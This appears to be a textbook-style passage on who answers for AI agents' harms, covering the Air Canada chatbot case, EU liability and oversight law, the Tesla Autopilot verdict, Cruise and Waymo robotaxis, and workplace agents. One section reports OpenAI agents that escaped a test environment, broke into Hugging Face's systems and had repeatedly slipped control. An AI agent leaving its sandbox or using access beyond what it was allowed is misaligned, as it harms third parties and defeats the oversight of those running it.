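Ines's firm can decide who has to explain a wrong booking, but when an agent harms somebody outside the firm, the law decides who pays. This affects what companies build. A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. If it can pass the cost on to users, a warning may be enough to protect it.

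The *maker* develops the agent, the *operator* is the organisation that deploys it, and the *user* gives it instructions or sits at the wheel. One company can be both maker and operator.

### An airline and its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying their ticket. It also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada then refused to refund the difference.

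In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers do not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

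Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore win a similar case, although Rivers did not say how much testing would be enough. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, while Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. An operator that wants to defend itself needs its own logs and test results. It could also prevent this kind of error by having the chatbot quote the fare rules instead of rewording them.

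The decision has little authority as a precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. But its main conclusion is conventional, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as a small step from existing law on pre-programmed tools.

Some older laws already cover automated systems that complete transactions. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets people cancel a transaction if they made a mistake while using a company's automated system, the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it, and they act promptly. The operator therefore has good reason to add a confirmation step or an undo button.

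### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Union's AI Act regulates operators more directly, but its oversight duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in recruitment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would qualify, but Ines's travel agent normally would not.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the maker must enable human overseers to do. The right-hand column lists ways a designer might meet each requirement in a recruitment agent.

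| The overseer must be able to | Possible design |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Error rates for each kind of job, and an alert when results change suddenly |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Planted errors that show overseers how many they miss |
| Interpret its output correctly | A link from each score to the relevant part of the application |
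| Ignore, override or reverse its output | A delay before rejection letters go out |
| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button that holds unsent letters and keeps every application |

Meeting the last requirement takes more than an off switch. If someone stops a recruitment agent after it has sent half of its rejection letters, the overseer needs to know which applicants have received one.

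Article 14 mentions automation bias, but only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness may not help much, since Skitka's students knew that their computer aid made mistakes and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A maker might try to meet the requirement with an on-screen warning. But the article also requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, so a regulator could reasonably ask how many errors they catch.

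Article 26 covers operators, which the Act calls deployers. They must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system on them.

Makers and operators need to cooperate, because either can undermine oversight. A maker can design a clear screen, but the operator decides how many applications each overseer must review per hour. The maker could test how many errors overseers catch at different workloads and state a workload limit in its instructions. The operator would then have to follow that limit.

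These duties are not yet in force. National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the rules apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that people who use AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties.

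### Making software developers pay for defects

The AI Act relies mainly on regulators and fines. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) governs compensation for injuries and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet.

Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person does not have to show that the maker was careless. They must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people could be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after its release.

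This largely avoids Matthias's problem that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, because compensation does not depend on whether the maker could have predicted the harm. The main exception is for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, and some countries may exclude that defence. Makers can also be liable for faulty updates, or for failing to supply safety updates, while the software remains under their control.

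Suppose a household robot spills boiling water on its owner. She cannot inspect its software, so proving a defect could be very hard. The directive helps by having the court presume one in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
- The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- It obviously malfunctioned during ordinary or foreseeable use.

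If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she can ask the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both, but she must first show that what she wants presumed is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, though it will probably need a record of what the robot detected, what it decided and which software version it was running. This gives makers a reason to keep good logs even where no law specifically requires them.

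The directive leaves out much of the harm that software agents cause. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost or corrupted data, but not property or data used for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, invasions of privacy or discrimination by themselves, and companies cannot claim under it. Ines's firm could not use it to recover the price of a wrong ticket, and a job applicant could not use it against a biased recruitment agent. Both would have to rely on other laws, such as contract, negligence or discrimination law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

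The directive also depends on national law. Each EU country must pass its own version by 9 December 2026, and an injured person generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. A claim over the same accident could therefore be easier to prove in one country than in another. Products already on the market stay under the older rules, which did not clearly treat software as a product.

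### A distracted driver and a car that did not stop

The maker and the user may both contribute to an accident. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot steering and controlling the speed. He was still supposed to watch the road, but he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

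McGee admitted that nothing had prevented him from stopping. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) also records several facts that counted against Tesla:

- The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the parked vehicle and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alarm or brake.
- The owner's manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane county road.
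- Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months. He often restored it by putting the car in park and then back into drive.
- Federal accident investigators had already recommended that makers restrict such systems to suitable conditions and monitor drivers better.

Tesla asked the judge to decide the case in its favour before trial. Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, reports that she refused, partly because McGee had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. McGee had settled with the victims separately and was not a defendant. Tesla's bill, based on Reuters (2025), looked like this:

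| Damages | Jury's total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

Less than a fifth of what Tesla owed was compensation for its share of the victims' losses; the rest was punitive damages. If a maker found one-third responsible owed only compensation, it would have a financial reason to spend only a third as much on preventing crashes as those crashes cost the victims. Making the driver liable for the other two-thirds should make drivers more careful, but few could pay $86 million, and McGee didn't expect a crash. The punitive damages greatly increase the maker's incentive to prevent crashes, although juries award them to punish bad conduct, not to correct this shortfall.

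Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in crashes involving Autopilot were the drivers. In most US states, an injured driver who was 67 per cent at fault would have received nothing. A defect that costs a maker millions when it injures a bystander can therefore cost it little when it injures the user.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, says the plaintiffs faulted the car for lacking three features: a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The Chamber argues that these features were not standard in 2019 and that the extra braking could have caused false alarms and rear-end crashes. That risk is real, and the designers of Auto GCAS faced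 a similar one, but it does not explain why Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads that its own manual excluded.

Causation is harder for the plaintiffs to prove. McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit and raising the speed to 62 mph. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that switching Autopilot off would not have stopped him from accelerating, and that he could have dropped his phone in any car. However, an ordinary car would not have given him the same reason to think he could safely look for it.

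The case also gives designers reasons to keep logs and act on them. Tesla's records showed that McGee kept ignoring warnings, yet the company did not seriously restrict his use of Autopilot. A lockout for the rest of the day would have been much harder to evade. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that the plaintiffs hired an expert who recovered crash data Tesla had repeatedly denied having. If a company hides or loses its logs, the other side in a lawsuit may recover them.

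The case is still under appeal. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). As of 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

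### Protecting the person in the driving seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles the driver's responsibility in advance. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anybody watching the road. While the vehicle drives itself, the person in the driving seat (the *user-in-charge*) cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. Every authorised vehicle must instead have a named company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, that is responsible for its driving. If the vehicle runs a red light, regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or suspend the authorisation. Hiding or misstating safety information can also be a crime.

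The user-in-charge keeps some duties, such as insuring the car. They also become responsible for the driving again if they take over, or if they don't respond in time to the car's prompt to do so. To make the handover fair to them, an authorised car must give a clear warning, allow enough time to respond, keep driving safely in the meantime and cope if nobody takes control. The Uber car in Tempe, which sounded its alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, would have fallen far short of these conditions.

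Under an earlier British law, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle pays people injured in a crash without waiting for regulators to decide who was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the maker.

The Act would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot needed a driver who was paying attention. A company could exploit this by making a car that nearly drives itself and calling it driver assistance, which leaves the user responsible for the driving. The Act limits this by banning marketing that could confuse people about whether a car can drive itself. But it gives no intermediate protection to drivers who have to supervise a system that seldom fails, although research on complacency suggests that they will supervise it badly.

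The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody knows yet whether it will make roads safer or encourage people to buy self-driving cars.

### An agent that leaves its task

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to KQED, the agents had been told to hack as part of the test, but not to leave the environment or attack another company. Responsibility is harder to settle here than in McGee's case because no user was supervising an ordinary task and no customer had bought a product.

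California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI has described the incident as a warning that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Both descriptions could be true, since a company can be responsible for releasing a dangerous agent even if it didn't choose the agent's actions.

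California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes two legal claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

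The other claim is public nuisance, which requires harm to a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that unsafe testing could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than it is worth to society. OpenAI could respond that a break-in at one company did not affect the public in this sense. Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance extends to dangerous products. A California appeals court accepted the claim in a 2017 lead paint case, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected it in a 2021 opioid case.

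OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had worked extensively to understand and address the problem since the incident. But if every lab knew about the danger, that also supports California's claim that OpenAI could have foreseen it.

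The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson after counting each of its misleading communications as a violation.

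Court-ordered changes could affect OpenAI more than the penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California wants to make the company set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

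The lawsuit may lead other labs to report less, because the figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI's own reports and the state also cites the company's past warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every lab to report such incidents and punishing those that hide them.

The case also shows a limit of the EU's AI Act, which excludes most research and testing of AI before its release. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether a laboratory test that reaches the real world by accident counts as such a test.

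### Does clear liability speed adoption?

Supporters of clear rules say that companies hesitate to use AI when they do not know who will pay for its mistakes. In a 2020 survey for the European Commission, 43 per cent of companies that planned to use AI but had not yet started named liability as an obstacle. This does not show that clearer rules would help, because some of these companies may have worried about having to pay, and a clear rule that operators always pay would worry them more.

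Agents have been adopted quickly despite unclear law where mistakes cost little or are easy to correct. In Stack Overflow's surveys, agent use at work nearly doubled in about a year, while courts had barely begun to consider agents. Clear liability may matter more for cars and medical devices, where one failure can cost millions.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce claims the opposite, that large verdicts such as the one against Tesla will deter companies from developing safer products. In *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026), an association of lawyers who represent injured people replies that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer designs. Both groups have a financial interest in the answer, so independent evidence from other industries is more useful.

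Evidence suggests that the amount of liability affects innovation. In 1993 Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that among American manufacturers, low to moderate liability costs were associated with more spending on research, while very high costs were associated with less. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 per cent. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo reported in 2017 that after American states limited the liability of healthcare providers, they produced fewer patents for medical devices. Doctors who face lawsuits may be more willing to buy devices that reduce mistakes, which gives inventors a reason to develop them.

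Galasso and Luo also found a case in which liability did deter innovation. In the early 1990s, American companies that supplied plastics for medical implants faced a sudden rise in the risk of lawsuits. Some large suppliers withdrew from the market, and new implant patents fell sharply. The suppliers earned little from implants compared with what a lawsuit could cost. An AI company that sells a cheap model to makers of medical robots could be in a similar position. The new EU directive can make suppliers of defective software components liable, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

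Shipments of small aircraft are more direct evidence of whether people adopt a product than patents or research spending. In 1994 the United States ended most claims against manufacturers over aircraft more than 18 years old. American manufacturers shipped about 930 small aircraft that year and about 2,800 in 2000. Cessna also resumed making piston-engined planes, which it had stopped in 1986. This suggests that reducing liability can increase supply, though rapid economic growth probably explains some of the rise.

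In 2012, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok reported that the end of manufacturers' liability under the same law was associated with a fall of about 13.6 per cent in the probability of an accident. Owners had retired older planes, flown less at night and taken more precautions, probably because they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay. This is a reason to leave some responsibility with users who can prevent accidents. It applies much less to someone supervising an agent that almost never fails, because people cannot simply choose to stay alert for hours in the way that pilots can choose not to fly at night.

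## What makes an agent acceptable to people who did not choose it?

Many people affected by an agent did not choose to use it. A pedestrian crosses in front of a driverless car that somebody else ordered, a customer contacts an airline and gets a chatbot, and an employee finds that her company has installed an agent on her laptop. Users who distrust an agent can choose not to give it work. To avoid an agent they did not choose, the customer may be able to switch airlines and the employee could look for another job, but the pedestrian would have to stay off the street.

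People who can't refuse an agent directly may still put pressure on whoever runs it, through regulators, councils, unions and sometimes vandalism. Self-driving taxis are a good example because two companies ran them in the same city, under the same regulators, with very different results.

### How Cruise lost its permit

In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed two robotaxi companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, partly because the cars kept getting in the way of fire engines.

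On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which ran her over. The car stopped, according to Fortune (2024), but its software mistook the accident for a side-on collision and began to pull over while she was pinned between its wheels. The car dragged her 20 feet, severely injuring her. Pulling over usually helps other road users by clearing the lane, but here the software's mistake made it dangerous.

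Cruise briefed officials the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise later published the firm's findings. According to Dan Luu's condensed version of the report, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) claimed that the video it saw ended before the dragging.

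The investigators interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. They found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators in those briefings. But they criticised Cruise for "a fundamental misapprehension" of its obligations to the public, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that GM was also the law firm's client and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

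The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise then paused its driverless service everywhere, its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24 per cent of its workforce. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis that December, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding. The cars came off the road because of the crash and Cruise's account of it, but money was a large part of why the service never came back.

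### Waymo's safety record

Waymo now operates in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In October 2026, it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

The company publishes a comparison between its crashes and those expected of human drivers over the same distance. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without anybody at the wheel. Its published figures imply roughly these totals:

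| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

The first row depends on an estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes between human drivers never reach the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles that found a similar reduction of 80 per cent. A separate study used insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 92 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers generally and 90 per cent fewer than for the newest human-driven cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability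 Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on city streets. The evidence on deaths is weaker because, at the US average of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected over the whole distance Waymo's cars have driven. The human figures used for comparison also exclude freeways.

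Miles driven are also an imperfect unit for comparing risk. Hatlestad (2026), a climate campaigner, says in the article *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that Waymo drove 121 million miles in California over 18 months, nearly half of them without a passenger. If every mile with a passenger requires another without one, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles become 1.34 per million passenger-carrying miles. That is still 64 per cent below the human rate of 3.77, which is the relevant comparison if the passenger would otherwise have driven. If she would have taken the bus, the robotaxi may have added risk.

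### What the crash figures leave out

A robotaxi can cause trouble without hitting anyone. In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to much of San Francisco and its traffic lights. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* (2026) summarises what *Fast Company* found in city records. Waymo's cars were supposed to treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign, but many froze and sent requests for help to remote staff, who were too few to answer them all. Cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed firefighters on their way to the substation. Emergency dispatchers spent almost three hours on 31 calls to Waymo.

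Each car followed a reasonable rule, which was to stop and ask for help when unsure. The rule failed because hundreds of cars became unsure at once. A company that tests its cars one at a time would miss this. People stuck behind the cars cannot press a button to make them move. Police in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty car so that it calls for support.

In a letter of 8 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration urged operators to keep their cars from interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026). Waymo had recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they illegally passed stopped school buses.

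Residents can see more crashes even as each car gets safer. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, although the company's crash rate per mile was falling. If a fleet drives four times as far and its crash rate drops by a quarter, it has three times as many crashes.

### Attacks, unions and councils

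A crowd burned an empty Waymo driverless car in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, and people set fire to several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes vandalism that left a passenger helpless inside. The actions of a few vandals reveal little about what most residents think, but they create a hard design problem, because anyone can trap a car that always stops for people by standing in front of it.

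Organised opposition has had mixed success. In January 2026, San Diego's transit board voted 12–1 to oppose Waymo's expansion without local regulation or oversight, according to KPBS's *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego* (2026). California's utilities commission approved the service despite the board's formal protest, and the service opened in September. That month, the city council unanimously asked the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars can operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Waymo's representative called the resolution premature and said the company had trained nearly 300 local emergency workers.

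*New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reports that the mayor, the taxi industry and labour unions have kept Waymo out of the city. Drivers' unions were also campaigning against it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in October (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*). In Texas, by contrast, state law has allowed driverless cars since 2017. Waymo added 771 vehicles there in six months, and the number of autonomous vehicles Tesla had registered rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November, according to *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (Texas Public Radio, 2026).

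Waymo's most serious setback came from California's DMV, which had previously allowed it to expand. The company had taken its cars off freeways in May 2026 after some drove into roadworks, and put them back in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November, three more cars entered a closed construction area near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

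### Safety, candour or consent?

The DMV's two decisions offer the closest comparison between the companies.

| | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet | Three cars entered roadworks and one tried to pass police |
| Injuries | Severe | None in the roadworks |
| Did the DMV say the company withheld information? | Yes | Not in its published reasons |
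| What the DMV stopped | All driverless operation in California | Driverless operation on freeways |

Candour probably explains part of the difference in severity. A regulator that trusts a company's reports can limit the ban to the situations where the reports show a problem. If it suspects that the company leaves things out, it cannot know which other situations are dangerous. But the Cruise crash was also much worse, so the comparison cannot show how much the missing information mattered. Waymo is not fully open either. Hatlestad says it has redacted where its cars stop away from the kerb and for how long. Waymo publishes plenty about injuries, where it does well, and much less about obstruction, which many residents complain about.

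Waymo's safety record must have helped it too, since few regulators would let a company expand if its cars hurt more people than human drivers did. Cruise had also published figures in 2023 showing fewer collisions per mile than human drivers, but they did not protect it after one terrible crash and a bad briefing.

Waymo and Cruise both expanded in San Francisco against the city's wishes, so local consent cannot explain why Waymo survived there and Cruise did not. It explains more about where Waymo operates. Waymo would have the same cars and record in New York as it has in San Diego, but opponents in San Diego, unlike those in New York, had no power to stop it. Local opposition seems to matter mainly where it has legal force.

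A better safety record would not satisfy everyone. San Diego's taxi drivers fear for their jobs, and a more reliable robotaxi is a greater threat to them. A company can improve its software to keep its cars from blocking ambulances, but addressing the drivers' complaint requires money, retraining or a limit on the number of cars.

### Whom should the car save?

In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published six online surveys of 1,928 Americans on whether the public would accept cars programmed to choose whom to harm. In one survey, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

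People were less keen to own such a car. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying one was 19 when they imagined it sacrificing them and a family member, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them. The median was also lower if the law required cars to minimise deaths (21) than if it did not (59).

Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a law could increase road deaths by delaying adoption. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and self-driving cars would prevent 80 per cent of them if they did all the driving. If they do half the driving, 600 people die. If a sacrifice rule puts buyers off and the cars do only a fifth of the driving, 840 die. The rule could hardly make up for those 240 extra deaths by changing whom the cars sacrifice in a crash.

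Later researchers questioned how much these answers reveal. In 2021 Julian De Freitas and colleagues argued that such dilemmas are too rare and artificial to guide the design of real cars, which need common sense in ordinary traffic. Waymo's difficulties with roadworks and dead traffic lights support their view that common sense matters more. Rose Martin and colleagues reported, also in 2021, that people were more willing to buy a car that minimises deaths when the questions made them consider both the passenger's and the pedestrian's position. Robotaxis also change the problem, because the passenger does not buy the car or choose its settings.

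In 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found a more general reluctance to let machines make moral decisions. In nine studies, they asked people whether a machine or a person should make such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People objected to the machine even when its decision turned out well, partly because they thought it could not fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to giving advice, or making it seem more expert, sometimes reduced the aversion but did not reliably remove it.

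In a 2025 study that Gray co-wrote, however, Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as slightly more trustworthy and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. The two results are compatible if people object more to a machine deciding than to its reasoning. Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. Asked to imagine an AI proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, only 3 per cent of Americans would rely on the AI alone, while 81 per cent wanted both the AI and a human.

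### Agents that employers install

At work, an employer usually chooses the agent and the employee has to work with it. Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University asked 1,500 American workers in 2025 about tasks in their own jobs. Wheeler and colleagues note that the survey covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. For each task, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted an AI to do it for them, and 52 AI experts rated whether an agent could. This sorts the tasks into four groups:

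| | Agents can do it | Agents cannot do it yet |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want it automated | "Green light" | Research opportunity |
| Workers do not want it automated | "Red light" | Low priority |

Workers favoured automating 46 per cent of the tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work. Shao and colleagues also matched the tasks to products from start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. About 41 per cent of the matches were in the red-light or low-priority groups, so a good deal of investment was going into agents that workers did not particularly want.

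The survey also measured how much human involvement each task should have:

- H1: the agent does the task alone.
- H2: the agent needs a little human input.
- H3: the person and the agent are equal partners.
- H4: the agent needs substantial human input.
- H5: the agent cannot work without continuous human involvement.

H3 was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The workers may have been protecting their jobs, or they may have known about parts of the task that the experts overlooked. An employer that assumes workers are only protecting their jobs could automate a job and find out too late that it included work the experts had missed.

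The experts' ratings are from early 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. As agents learn to do more, tasks move from the right-hand column of the table to the left, including tasks that workers want to keep. Better agents can therefore lead to more conflicts over automation unless workers' wishes also change.

Workers are much more hostile to an agent that gives them orders. In Quinnipiac's poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 80 per cent said they would be unwilling to have a job where an AI program assigned their tasks and set their schedule, and 15 per cent said they would be willing. Among people with jobs, 88 per cent of white-collar workers and 81 per cent of blue-collar workers were unwilling, though the gap may be partly chance because the subgroups are small.

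The question did not specify the pay or whether a human manager would hear appeals. People who need a job may also take one they told a pollster they would refuse. Delivery and ride-hailing drivers already get their tasks from software. Part of the objection may be to who owns AI. Only 5 per cent of respondents thought that people or organisations representing their interests were leading its development, while 47 per cent thought the opposite. Households in the tariff study had a similar concern when they asked for an independent body to run their energy agent.

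### When acceptance is evidence

Behnam Taebi distinguishes between social acceptance and ethical acceptability. A driver who keeps working for an app has accepted its software in the sense that he puts up with it, but that does not make the software fair to him. The distinction matters most for people like him, because tolerance is poor evidence of approval when refusing would mean losing their income.

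Rejection can also be misleading. If Waymo's cars were as safe in New York as they have been elsewhere, keeping them out would mean that human drivers injure some pedestrians who would otherwise have been unharmed. Those pedestrians have no lobby because nobody can know in advance who they will be, whereas taxi drivers know what they stand to lose. The taxi drivers' interests still matter, and a city could reasonably decide to allow the safer cars and have the companies help pay for the lost livelihoods.

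Acceptance is better evidence of acceptability when people know the relevant facts and can refuse without much trouble. Waymo's passengers meet both conditions fairly well, because they can read its crash figures and call an ordinary taxi. Their rides show that the service is acceptable to them, but not that it is acceptable to a cyclist who has to steer around a stalled car. San Diego's residents can't refuse the service, because the state decided for them, and they lack relevant facts because much of the data on stoppages is secret.

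Operators and governments could change this. A city could license robotaxis for two years at a time and make the stoppage data public before its council votes on renewal. An employer could let staff switch off a new agent for six months without penalty, then count how many left it on.

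## Can trust and responsibility be written into an agent's planner?

A planner chooses an agent's next action in a fraction of a second. For trust or responsibility to affect that choice, someone has to express it in a form that software can compute. Researchers have tried enforcing written rules on the agent, having the agent estimate how much a person trusts it, and defining fault with a formula.

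### What an agent can do and what it may do

In their 2004 chapter, Bradshaw and colleagues wanted people to be able to limit any agent, no matter who had programmed it. Their approach separates what an agent is able to do from what it is allowed to do. For example, Ines's travel agent is able to charge any account whose details it finds in the firm's files, but a policy that the firm writes separately from the agent's code determines whether it is allowed to.

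Software between the agent and everything it acts on checks each action against the policy. This works whether or not the agent agrees to the policy or knows about it, so the policy also restricts a badly written or malicious agent. The firm can change the policy while the agent is running, and so adjust the agent's autonomy without reprogramming it.

An *authorisation* permits or forbids an action. An *obligation* requires an action, or waives a requirement that would otherwise apply. Ines's firm might write one rule of each kind:

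| Rule | Example | What the enforcing software does |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | The agent may buy refundable fares under £300 | Lets the purchase through |
| Forbid | It may not charge a client's travel account | Blocks the charge |
| Require | It must text Ines within ten minutes of changing a flight | Sends the text itself if the agent has not |
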